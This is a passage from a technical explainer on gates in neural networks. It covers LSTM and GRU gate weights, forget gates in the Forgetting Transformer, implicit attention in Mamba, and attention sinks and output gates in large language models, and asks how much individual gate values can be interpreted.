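With the equations above, the candidate from step j has the weight zⱼ × (1 − zⱼ₊₁) × … × (1 − zₜ), and the initial state has the weight (1 − z₁) × … × (1 − zₜ). These weights always sum to 1. At the start, the initial state has all the weight. Each step then multiplies the existing weights, which sum to 1, by 1 − zₜ and gives the new candidate the weight zₜ, so they still sum to (1 − zₜ) + zₜ = 1.

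Update gates of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 keep the same shares of the old state at steps 2 to 4 as in the LSTM example. The four candidates get weights of 0.2025, 0.045, 0.45 and 0.1, and the initial state gets the remaining 0.2025. The initial state is usually zero, so it takes up weight without adding anything, like the phantom item in a softmax with a sink term.

### Why the weights are only conditional

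These weights are exact for one run of the network, with every gate fixed at its value in that run. They don't measure the effect of removing a word, because the gates and candidates depend on the previous hidden state and therefore on all the earlier words.

Suppose that deleting the first word in the LSTM example raises the forget gate at step 3 from 0.5 to 0.9. The second word's weight then rises from 0.45 to 0.81, although the word itself hasn't changed. The second candidate may also change, because the network computed it partly from the first word. Step 2's contribution in the table may therefore include information about the first word, in which case the first word's weight of 0.405 understates how much it matters.

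Levy and colleagues removed parts of an LSTM and retrained it to test how much each part mattered. On a standard language-modelling test, the full LSTM had a perplexity of 83.9. Computing the candidate from the current word alone improved this to 80.5. When the gates also depended only on the current word, perplexity was 83.3, about the same as the full model. Removing all the gates raised it to 140.9. In English–German translation, the four versions scored 38.2, 37.8, 37.0 and 26.5, in the same order, on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations where higher is better.

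The weighted sum seems to account for most of an LSTM's performance, and a simpler network whose gates depend only on the current word is much easier to analyse. But the simpler networks were trained separately, so an ordinary LSTM may still rely on the dependencies they lack. Removing every gate also can't show what any particular gate value means.

### From forget gates to the Forgetting Transformer

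Some later designs use gates without summing over time. Highway networks (2015) use a gate in each layer to mix the layer's output with its unchanged input, much as a GRU mixes new and old states. Gated linear units multiply one linear transformation of a vector by the sigmoid of another, and Qiu and colleagues put a gate of the same form into attention layers. Neither highway networks nor gated linear units combine different items, so their gates can't select among them.

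Linear attention is a closer link between recurrence and attention. It replaces the exponential of the query–key product with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a function that gives positive numbers. The layer can then add up its past items in a single matrix S before any query arrives. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, start from a version with a forget gate:

Sₜ = fₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ

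Here vₜ and kₜ are the value and key of the current token. The output is Sₜφ(qₜ) divided by a normalising sum. Unrolling S, as with the LSTM memory, shows that the match between the query and item j is now multiplied by fⱼ₊₁ × … × fₜ.

Nothing in this factor depends on φ, so Lin and colleagues put the exponential back and kept the forget gates. With the factors written as logarithms, the unnormalised weight of item j for query i is

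exp(score of j + log fⱼ₊₁ + … + log fᵢ)

The layer divides this by the sum of the same expression over all items up to i. Each head computes one forget gate per token, fₜ = σ(w · xₜ + b), from the token's state as it enters the layer.

In the bridge example, suppose the architect, date and ferry passages are steps 1 to 3, the question comes at step 4, and the forget gates are again 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 at steps 2 to 4. If we ignore the question's attention to itself, the weights change from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.585, 0.239 and 0.176. The ferry timetable's weight nearly doubles because the gate of 0.5 at step 3 halves the two earlier passages' weights before normalization. The gate at step 4 scales all three passages equally, so it has no effect here. In a real layer, where the question also attends to itself, that gate would move attention from the passages to the question token.

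A low forget gate moves attention away from everything before a token and towards that token and whatever follows it, whereas the logarithmic gate in the previous section weakened one item. As with a value gate, a different question would not change the passages' gates.

The gates also carry information about position. If every gate in a head had the same fixed value, each item's weight would shrink by a constant factor per token of distance, which is how a method called ALiBi encodes position. The Forgetting Transformer works without any other position information. A small product of forget gates may therefore mean only that an item is far away, whether or not it is relevant. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) describes the Forgetting Transformer as a transformer layer with selective exponential decay.

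Lin and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on texts of 16,384 tokens. Within that length, the Forgetting Transformer was nearly perfect at finding a sentence planted in a long text, while recurrent models such as Mamba-2 did poorly. Forget gates evidently don't stop the model from retrieving distant information. One reason may be that decay varies between heads. In gate maps of two heads, one had strong decay and attended to nearby tokens, while the other had weak decay and attended across the whole text. This comparison only observes selected heads and doesn't test the effect of changing their gates.

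### Recurrent networks that implement attention

A recurrent network can also learn to do what attention does without an attention layer. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build a gated recurrent network that computes linear attention exactly. Its simplified gates multiply two linear transformations of a vector, without a sigmoid. Gates at the input multiply keys by values. Some recurrent units add up these products without forgetting any, while others keep only the current query. Gates at the output then multiply the stored sums by the query.

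The researchers trained such a network with 100 recurrent units to imitate a linear attention layer with four-channel inputs. Their most compact construction needs 14 units, 10 for the key–value products and 4 for the query. After training, they could remove 86 units without changing what the network computed, which left 14. The remaining units kept either everything or nothing, as the construction requires.

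In this network, the numbers that gates multiply by are parts of keys, values and queries. A value of 0.3 could therefore be one entry of a query, which is a problem for anyone who interprets a gate as a measure of importance.

A single LSTM layer could also implement linear attention, with the query in its output gate, but training didn't find that solution. The LSTM imitated attention about as well as the GRU, which Zucchet and colleagues show can't implement this construction. Yet the GRU did best of the networks they compared on a separate task, which required inferring a linear rule from examples in the input, so a network can use context well without anything like attention. These experiments used small networks on artificial tasks, so they show what gates can learn to do but don't establish how often large models do it.

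### Attention matrices extracted from Mamba

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent models that researchers have scaled up to billions of parameters. For one channel, their core is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Aₜ acts like a forget gate and Bₜ like an input gate, while Cₜ determines what the layer reads from its state. Mamba computes all three from the current input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the recurrence and get an implicit attention weight from token j to token i:

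Cᵢ × (Aᵢ × … × Aⱼ₊₁) × Bⱼ

Cᵢ acts as a query, Bⱼ acts as a key, and the product between them is the accumulated forgetting. Unlike an LSTM, the layer doesn't use its previous hidden state to compute these factors, so the decomposition of this core is less conditional. But it produces many matrices. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, compared with 3 heads in a similar transformer, and each channel's matrix is itself a sum of several. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get a readable map.

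Ali and colleagues tested attention maps from Mamba and a transformer by blacking out parts of images. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are blacked out first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are. In the first test, where lower is better, Mamba's raw attention maps scored 17.3, compared with 20.7 for the transformer's. In the second, where higher is better, Mamba's scored 34.0 and the transformer's scored 40.8. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower both scores without making its maps more or less faithful.

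Comparing two maps of the same model avoids that problem. The first version left out parts of the Mamba layer, including a branch that gates the output and a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) added these parts and extended the method to two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV. On the same masking tests, Mamba's raw maps improved from 17.3 to 13.3 and from 34.0 to 47.7. This is good evidence that the more complete map is more faithful to the model.

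The evidence about the gate branch itself is weaker. Leaving the branch out of the calculation reduced the maps' overlap with object outlines from 62.5 to 55.8 per cent. But people drew those outlines, so the drop shows only that the gate makes the maps more plausible.

In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) object that the earlier methods don't separate what each token contributes. Mamba applies a nonlinear function after its convolution has mixed neighbouring tokens, so their contributions can't be split exactly. LaTIM approximates the split and measures the length of each token's contribution vector, which implicit attention weights alone leave out. Pitorro and Treviso also built a version of Mamba without the nonlinear function, which makes the split exact but requires retraining.

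Pitorro and Treviso compared the methods on a copying task, where the token that the model should use at each step is known. For Mamba-2, average precision in picking out that token rose from 0.49 with implicit attention to 0.86 with LaTIM. For the original Mamba, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.41 when LaTIM measured contributions the same way. They call this a faithfulness evaluation, but it assumes that the model finds the token in the expected way.

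In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the tested models completed correctly. They zeroed the implicit attention from the subject ("Beats Music") to the last token, in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and this clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. The effect was strongest in the later middle layers, as in transformers.

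The researchers then sorted each layer's channels by how quickly they forget. Cutting the subject's connection through the slowest third had nearly the same effect as cutting it through all channels, while cutting it through the fastest third did little or nothing. Slow forgetting therefore predicts which channels carry the fact. However, they sorted the channels by a learned decay parameter that is the same for every input. To explain a particular answer, someone would read the part of the forget factor that changes from token to token, which the sorting didn't use.

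Endy and colleagues also warn that a knockout puts the model into an unnatural state. For example, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final layers of the original Mamba raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however likely it had been before. They have no explanation for this. It seems unlikely that the model was so much better at recalling facts all along, so a change in probability after a knockout can't always be taken at face value.

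### Reading gate values directly

Other researchers have looked at the gate values themselves. They commonly report how often each gate is saturated, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9, a measure that Baan and colleagues credit to Karpathy and colleagues (2015). This shows whether a gate behaves like a switch, but it can hide large differences in memory. For example, GRU update gates of 0.09 and 0.009 both count as closed, but after 50 steps at those values, the first leaves less than 1 per cent of the old state and the second leaves 64 per cent.

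Baan and colleagues compared GRU networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Each network had to apply two lookup tables in sequence to a string of three binary digits. Five baseline networks learned only from the correct answers, while five guided networks also learned where to attend at each step. The guided networks generalised much better to new combinations of tables.

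The researchers then trained simple classifiers to identify the current table from the gates in the part of the network that produces the answer. In the guided networks, about 22 update gates were enough for 96 per cent accuracy. In the baseline networks, using all the update gates gave only 53 per cent. The reset gates gave similar results. So how much we can learn from gates can depend heavily on training, even when the architecture is identical.

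A classifier can show that the gates contain information about the table, but not that the network uses it. For example, classifiers could identify the table with 98 per cent accuracy from the hidden states of the part of the baseline networks that reads the input, but these networks still generalised badly. Baan and colleagues also intervened by swapping whole components between guided and baseline networks. That can locate the part responsible for better generalisation, but it doesn't test individual gate values.

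In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) examined saliency, or how strongly the score of the model's decision would respond to a tiny change in a gate. Their model combines LSTMs with attention and judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three different second sentences. The attention maps looked much the same for all three, although the model gave a different, correct answer for each.

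Gate saliency did differ. For "A kid is having fun in the garden with her family", which neither follows from the first sentence nor contradicts it, saliency was concentrated on the last few words. That makes sense, because the first sentence doesn't mention a family. For "A kid is taking a nap in the garden", the second LSTM layer had its highest saliency at "nap", the word that creates the contradiction.

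These patterns look convincing, but they come from a few example sentences and are hard to interpret precisely. Ghaeini and colleagues combined all the channels of each gate into a single length, which hides whether opening the gate would strengthen or weaken the decision. A forget gate also acts on what the memory already holds, so high forget-gate saliency at "family" means that the decision depends on how much of the earlier sentence the LSTM keeps at that point. It doesn't show that the model relies on the word "family". The input gates would be a better place to look for that reliance. Closing them on "with her family" should make the model answer that the second sentence follows from the first, but Ghaeini and colleagues did not try this.

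## What do gates learn to do in large language models?

Gates on attention outputs in large language models mostly learn to stay nearly closed. When a head without a gate has nothing useful to add, it achieves a similar effect by putting most of its attention on an attention sink, usually the first token of the text, which contributes almost nothing.

### How a head does nothing without a gate

Suppose the bridge passages follow a start token with a score of 4.6 and a value of (0, 0). The start token then receives 90 per cent of the attention, and the three passages receive 0.067, 0.025 and 0.009. The output shrinks from (1.42, 0.58) to (0.14, 0.06), which is almost exactly what a scalar output gate of 0.1 would do.

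Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) introduced gating as a remedy for this behaviour in *Quantizable Transformers*. They wanted to store a network's internal values with 8 bits each so that it would run more efficiently, but a few values were so large that rounding badly distorted the rest. In BERT, more than 97 per cent of these outliers occurred at separators, full stops and commas. The head linked to the worst channel gave nearly all its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small. A vision transformer did much the same with uninformative background patches.

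Bondarenko and colleagues think the softmax causes the outliers. It never outputs an exact zero, so a head can only push the other weights towards zero by giving the sink a much higher score. Training keeps rewarding a wider gap. Normalisation between layers shrinks large values, so the previous layer has to produce enormous ones to preserve the gap.

They therefore gave each head a small sigmoid gate, which added less than 0.009 per cent to BERT's size. They also tried clipping the softmax so that it could output exact zeros. Rounding an ordinary BERT to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.49 to about 1,300, while a version with a clipped softmax had a perplexity of about 4.55 after rounding. Gating also reduced the outliers enough for 8-bit storage, without hurting performance.

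### Which gates help most

Qiu and colleagues tested gates at a much larger scale. They compared more than 30 variants, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses only 2.54 billion parameters per token. The longest training runs covered 3.5 trillion tokens. They compared gate placements in the larger model, trained on 400 billion tokens. All the gates in this table are per-channel. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

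| Change to the model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Gate on head outputs | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Gate after the output matrix | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |
| 16 more query heads, no gate | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Four more experts, no gate | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |

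Gates on head outputs and values helped clearly more than the other gates. Extra parameters can't explain the difference, because four more experts added twice as many parameters as output gates did but improved the model far less.

Gates improve language models partly by adding a nonlinear step, which can help even if the gates don't select information. In an ordinary attention layer, nothing nonlinear separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so the two act on each item like a single, rather restricted matrix. A gate on the values or the head outputs adds a nonlinear step between them, but a gate after the output matrix does not. Qiu and colleagues tested this explanation by normalising each head's output, which is also nonlinear, instead of gating it. Perplexity fell to 5.847, about two-thirds of the improvement from output gates. Lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that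 gates have learned to select particular information.

The gain was smaller in the 1.7-billion-parameter models. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with output gates and 6.180 without, at equal parameter counts. Gates also made training more stable. In a deeper version trained on a trillion tokens, the ungated model failed at a high learning rate. The gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078 at that rate, better than the ungated model's 7.363 at a lower rate.

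### Which properties of a gate matter

Qiu and colleagues then changed the gates one property at a time and recorded how much attention the first token received, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Mean gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Output gate, per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Output gate, one per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
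| Output gate, shared across heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Value gate, per channel | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Output gate, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Output gate, kept above 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The attention sink nearly disappears only when gates differ between heads, depend on the query token and can fall close to zero. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 leaves the sink almost unchanged. This fits the idea that sinks let a head contribute almost nothing, because such a gate can at most halve the head's output.

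The paper states that shared gates and value gates do not reduce attention to the first token, but its figures show that they reduce this attention sink by about a third.

The better predictions don't seem to come from removing the attention sink. Gates shared across heads leave four times as much attention on the first token as separate scalar gates do, yet perplexity is nearly the same (5.801 and 5.792).

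The gate with the same value for every input captures about 40 per cent of the improvement, probably by changing how training proceeds. It multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which the output matrix could do instead, so it gives the finished model no ability that an ungated one lacks. Qiu and colleagues suggest nonlinearity as the likely reason for the improvement, but multiplying by a fixed number is a linear operation.

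The largest difference between gated and ungated models appeared on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models further on texts of 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, the long-context test. At that length, the gated model scored 79.77 and the ungated one 79.50, which is practically equal. The researchers then used a method called YaRN to extend the models' position encoding to 128,000 tokens without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. The extension also lowered scores at 32,000 tokens, to 72.88 for the gated model and 37.94 for the ungated one.

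Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that ungated models rely on attention sinks tuned to the old position encoding, while gates depend on it less directly. They say they have no rigorous explanation. The gated and ungated models performed about equally before their context was stretched, which suggests that sinks do little harm at lengths a model has trained on.

### When gating removes sinks

An output gate does not change its own layer's softmax weights, so the drop from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent must come from training, during which the gate made an attention sink unnecessary.

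*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how sinks usually form. An early layer gives the first token enormous values in a few channels. Normalisation then divides the token's vector by its length, which makes all the other channels very small. The result is nearly the same vector in every text, so the token's key is nearly constant too, and many heads can learn queries that match it. The token's meaning hardly matters, since in the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced the enormous values when placed first.

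Sun and colleagues also trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models with different gates and measured the sink ratio, which reflects how common sinks are across heads. The ratio was 46.0 per cent without gates. Gates that depended on the token's current internal state cut it to 4.5 per cent with one gate per channel and 6.4 per cent with one per head. A single gate for all heads left it at 31.2 per cent, consistent with the result for shared gates above. It stayed above 41 per cent with gates that were fixed or depended only on position.

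Perhaps the most informative gates in this series depended on the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before any layer has processed it. Their values can differ between a comma and a name but don't depend on the surrounding text, and these gates left the sink ratio at 31.1 per cent. Gates that replace sinks therefore seem to need information about context, which the token's internal state has picked up in earlier layers.

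Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate, no longer needed once the model has a real one. Adding per-channel gates barely changed perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.0, so the substitute seems to have worked well enough. They also removed most sinks without gates by training only on predictions that had at least 1,024 tokens of text before them, which reduced the sink ratio to 13.0 per cent. They think sinks help heads to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

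Results from smaller models are similar. Wang trained models of up to 350 million parameters with value gates, sink terms or both. At 124 million parameters, the ungated model gave the first token 6.0 per cent of its attention and shrank that token's value vector to 0.42 times the usual length. With a value gate that depended on the vector's channels, the first token was still a sink and received more attention, 7.1 per cent, but the model no longer shrank the vector because the gate suppressed it instead. A sink term, which works as a gate that depends on the query, cut attention to the first token to 0.5 per cent.

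The first token isn't the only possible sink, so low attention to it doesn't prove that a model has no sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* tested this by inserting an end-of-text marker at different places in otherwise identical texts. It used matched pairs of 410-million-parameter models, with and without output gates. The marker became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 per cent of tests without gates and in 71 to 99 per cent with them. Gating left the sink in place but reduced the attention it received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. With the marker three-quarters of the way through the text, its share of attention fell from 23.7 to 8.6 per cent.

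Without a marker, gating did change the location of the strongest sink. The first token was the strongest sink in 58 per cent of tests on the ungated model but only 17 per cent on the gated one. The term "attention-sink-free" in the title of Qiu and colleagues' paper therefore fits their measurements of the first token better than it fits gated models in general.

The same paper describes another way gates may keep sinks from growing. Without gates, many later tokens read from the first one, so their training signals add up on its value vector. The combined signal was 25 times as strong as the average for other tokens in the ungated model, and 5.7 times as strong in the gated model, where the gate scales each contribution in the backward pass as well as the forward pass. The enormous internal values also shrank with gating. In a separate pair of models with about a billion parameters, the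 largest was 17,536 without gates and 378 with them.

A model can also have gates without using them to remove its attention sinks. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models with about one million parameters and tested them on at most 768 tokens, far short of the million in the title. Gating lowered attention to the first token from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent, but three ungated runs that differed only in their random seed gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 per cent, so the difference could easily be chance. After only 1,500 training steps, the gates had not learned to close, and their mean value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model.

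Their more convincing result came from changing the training task. When the ungated model had to predict only the answer to a final question, instead of every token, attention to the first token fell from 31.6 to 4.9 per cent. The model answered about equally well either way. Whether a sink appears therefore depends on how a model was trained as well as on its architecture, and so does what its gates do.

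### Do gates filter out irrelevant context?

Qiu and colleagues suggest that closed gates may filter out context that is irrelevant to the query token. Their main evidence is that output gates, which depend on the query token, have lower values than value gates and lead to better predictions. If they were right, an output gate's value would come close to measuring how relevant the context is to that token.

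This comparison is weaker than it looks because the per-channel output gates have eight times as many parameters as the per-channel value gates. With one gate per head, both kinds add very few parameters, and the difference in perplexity nearly disappears (5.792 for output gates and 5.808 for value gates).

A gate value can also be low for reasons other than irrelevance. Gating reduced the average size of the head outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the level in the ungated model. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that gates replace sinks. But heads without a sink produce larger outputs before gating, and these have to be scaled back down, so gate values may be low partly because they make this adjustment.

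When the researchers multiplied every output by the average gate value instead of its own gate, fewer values ended up near zero. The real gates therefore scale some channels or tokens quite differently from others.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* looked at what this selectivity targets. The gates kept 4.7 per cent of the energy in the output patterns most closely tied to sinks and 4.4 per cent in the patterns least tied to them, so they did not shrink the sink-related patterns more. A difference appeared only after the researchers put all channels on the same scale. By that measure, the gates preserved 74 per cent of the sink-related patterns and 94.5 per cent of the others. Replacing each token's gates with their average removed most of that difference. This shows that the channels matter, but not that the gates separate relevant from irrelevant text.

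An output gate has a limited ability to filter what a head retrieves, because the layer computes the gate before the head retrieves anything from the context. For example, a head that copies names, like those that supplied "Sally" after "Aunt", could have a gate that learns to open at "Aunt", which a name often follows, and close at a comma, where a name seldom needs copying. But the gate might open just as wide at "Aunt" when no aunt has been named earlier in the text. Its value would then reflect whether the head is usually helpful at this kind of token, rather than whether the present context contains anything relevant.

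The gate could do better if earlier layers had already computed whether the text names an aunt. Embedding gates fail to remove sinks, so gates probably do use some information from earlier layers. Nobody has shown what that information is. It might concern the relevance of particular passages, but it could equally be the word's grammatical role or whether an earlier layer has already computed an answer. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues compared gate values on relevant and irrelevant context while keeping the query token the same.

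Wang makes a sharper distinction, writing that an output gate "can abstain but cannot filter individual values". An experiment shows that abstaining and filtering can be told apart. Wang corrupted the shortest value vectors in each head by adding vectors from unrelated texts, then measured how much the prediction error rose. The test used one of the three 124-million-parameter models that Wang had trained for each design.

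| Design | Attention to corrupted items | Rise in error, moderate corruption | Rise in error, doubled corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 36% | 0.110 | 2.63 |
| Sink term | 20% | 0.021 | 0.13 |
| Value gate based on length | 44% | 0.042 | 4.40 |
| Value gate based on channels | 22% | 0.029 | 0.26 |

The model with a sink term handled the corrupted items better because it attended to them less. The model with the length-based gate attended to them more than the ungated model did, but its error rose less, so the gate must have filtered out some of the damage.

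However, the gate was filtering values by length, not relevance. When Wang doubled the corruption, the added vectors made the corrupted values long enough to pass through the gate, and the model did worse than the one without a gate. In this case, an open gate was not a reliable sign of useful content.

The evidence best supports the view that output gates learn how much a head should contribute at a given token, and that they use some contextual information to do so. The claim that they filter out irrelevant context is still a guess.

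### Are attention maps without sinks more faithful?

Attention maps from gated models look more plausible, but they are not necessarily more faithful to how the model computes its output. In one layer of Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, 83 per cent of the attention went to the first token, compared with 4 per cent in the gated model. Without this attention sink, the map shows attention to actual words.

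Two versions of the bridge example illustrate the problem: one head has a sink and no gate, and the other has an output gate of 0.1 and no sink.

| | Start token | Architect | Opening date | Ferry timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights with a sink | 0.900 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| Attention weights with a gate | 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Effective weights with a gate | 0 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

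Both heads pass on the same information. In the first map, the reader can tell from the sink's large share that the head contributes little. In the second, the head appears to rely heavily on the architect passage, and only the gate value shows that it contributes little. An attention map from a gated model can therefore be more misleading than one with a sink if the reader leaves out the gates. Since the mean gate value is 0.116, this problem wouldn't be rare.

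The sink also doesn't change how the passages rank or the ratios between their weights. Deleting the sink's column from an ungated model's attention map and rescaling the rest gives the same picture as the gated head. Gating could improve the ranking only by leading the model to learn different scores during training, which is possible but needs evidence.

None of the papers in this section tests whether attention maps from gated models are more faithful than those from ungated models. One could test this by deleting the words each model attends to most and measuring how much its predictions worsen, as Ali and colleagues did with image patches. This test would have the same problem they had with Mamba, because two separately trained models may simply differ in how well they handle missing input.

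The closest thing to a test, in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, used hidden states rather than attention maps. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the next token from each layer of a gated and an ungated model. In layers 8 to 28, the gated model's classifiers at first did far better, while the ungated model's did worse than uniform guessing. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers put all the channels on the same scale, and longer training closed nearly all the rest. The ungated model's hidden states held about the same information, but their enormous values made it harder to extract. Gating might likewise make attention maps easier to read without making them more informative.

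### Released models with gates

Some AI companies now build output gates into their models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses the design that Qiu and colleagues tested. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, has gated attention in some of its layers, according to Rizwan and colleagues. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the sink term instead. Wang found that 34 to 48 per cent of the attention in gpt-oss-20b goes to the phantom item, which corresponds to an average gate value between 0.52 and 0.66. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architecture of their strongest models, so it is unclear how common such gates are in those models.

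These systems are also harder to interpret than the models in the experiments. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use softmax attention with gates. The other 69 are recurrent layers with forget gates and produce no softmax weights. An attention map of Kimi K3 therefore covers about a quarter of its layers, and low attention to the first token in those layers is not evidence about the rest. Rizwan and colleagues have published a plan for measuring attention sinks in Kimi K3 in contexts of up to a million tokens, with success criteria fixed in advance, but have not yet carried it out.

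## Does a gate value mean anything on its own?

A gate value means fairly little on its own, because the rest of the network receives only the product of the gate, the attention weight and the value vector. The main exception is a gate very close to 0, which lets hardly anything through.

### Different gates, same output

Suppose a head with per-item gates reads two items, A and B. All three rows of this table give exactly the same output:

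| Attention weights (A, B) | Gate values (A, B) | Effective weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.18, 0.36 |
| 0.333, 0.667 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.36 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.45 | 0.18, 0.36 |

The gates favour B in the top row and A in the bottom row, and treat both alike in the middle.

Without B, A would get all the attention. If A's gate stayed the same, its effective weight would then equal its gate value, which is 0.3, 0.54 or 0.9 depending on the row. So a per-item gate value does mean something on its own, namely the effective weight the item would have if the head attended to nothing else.

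A real network can't offset changes in its gates with changes in attention this freely. To move from one row to another on every input, its attention scores would have to change by exactly enough to cancel the change in the gates' logarithms. Because scores are dot products and gates are sigmoids, exact cancellation is generally impossible, although two networks could come close.

The range of the gates also limits the trade. Yu and Ha's design usually has a gate floor of 0.05, so gates can change the ratio between two items by a factor of up to 20. They raised the floor to 0.7 for two of their models, which reduces that factor to 1.43. The higher floor also keeps the total effective weight at 0.7 or above, so none of the three rows could occur.

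Attention weights have a similar problem even without gates, because different weights can give the same output. In the bridge example, the ferry timetable's value (1, 1) lies halfway between the architect's (2, 0) and the opening date's (0, 2). The original weights of 0.665 for the architect, 0.245 for the date and 0.090 for the timetable give an output of (1.42, 0.58). Weights of 0.71, 0.29 and 0 give the same output, and so do weights of 0.42, 0 and 0.58, which give the date passage no weight.

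In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) define attention weights as identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. They prove that the weights are not identifiable when the number of tokens exceeds the number of value channels by at least two, because some combination of weight changes must then cancel out in the output. Softmax weights are all above 0, so a small enough change of this kind keeps them positive. BERT-base has 64 channels per head, so its attention weights are not identifiable for any text longer than 65 tokens.

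Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak of attention on separators. But the corrected weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights as shares.

I think this result is less damaging than it sounds, because anyone with access to the network can read the weights directly instead of inferring them from the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also considers alternative weights only if the head's own query–key computation can produce them. Weights that give the same output now can also behave differently when an item changes. If the date passage's value became (0, 4), the date channel would rise from 0.58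 to 1.07 under the original weights but stay at 0.58 under the weights that ignore the date passage.

### A gate value leaves out size

A gate of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 passes on a vector of length 2, while a gate of 0.9 on a vector of length 1 passes on a vector of length 0.9, less than half as long.

The sizes of the values a gate multiplies are partly arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying a head's value matrix by a positive number and dividing its output matrix by the same number leaves the head's contribution unchanged. If a per-channel gate sits between the two matrices, each channel can have its own factor. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the same freedom to rescale in gated feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers.

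This is a problem for anyone who wants to average gates over channels. Suppose the earlier gates, 0.1 for people and 0.9 for dates, act on the output (1.42, 0.58). Their plain average is 0.5. Their average weighted by the size of each channel is 0.33, because they let through 0.66 out of 2.00. If we multiply the date channel by 10 and divide the output matrix's entries for that channel by 10, the model makes the same predictions with the same gates, but the weighted average rises to 0.74.

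This example assumes the gates depend on the token's state as it enters the layer, as in Qiu and colleagues' design. A gate that depends on the length of the value vector, like one of Wang's, would change with the rescaling.

Per-channel gates do remove another ambiguity. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that, without a gate, any invertible matrix can mix the value channels as long as the output matrix undoes the mixing. An individual channel therefore has no fixed identity. A separate gate on each channel rules out most such mixing.

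The gate's own matrix can't absorb an arbitrary factor either, because doubling a sigmoid's input doesn't double its output. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) makes this point about a closely related gate. But the scale of small gates is nearly arbitrary. Lowering the sigmoid's input by 0.69 takes a gate from 0.9 to 0.82, from 0.2 to 0.11 and from 0.1 to 0.053. If all of a head's gates are small, this nearly halves them, and doubling the output matrix nearly cancels the change. The average gate in Qiu and colleagues' large model was 0.116, so the difference between one head's gates at around 0.05 and another's at around 0.1 may not mean much.

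Measuring contributions after the output matrix, as norm-based analyses of attention do, avoids the arbitrary scale.

### A gate value leaves out sign

Sigmoid gates are never negative, so they can't show whether an item counted for or against the answer. Suppose one passage dates the bridge to 1932 and another to 1935, and both have a gate of 0.9 and an effective weight of 0.22. The first might raise the score of "1932" by 0.44 and the second might lower it by 0.44, leaving the score unchanged.

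Yu and Ha note that whether a contribution supports the right prediction depends on the direction of the value vector, the other items and the later parts of the network. Low gates are similarly ambiguous. Training may have closed a gate because the item was irrelevant or because it was highly relevant to a wrong answer.

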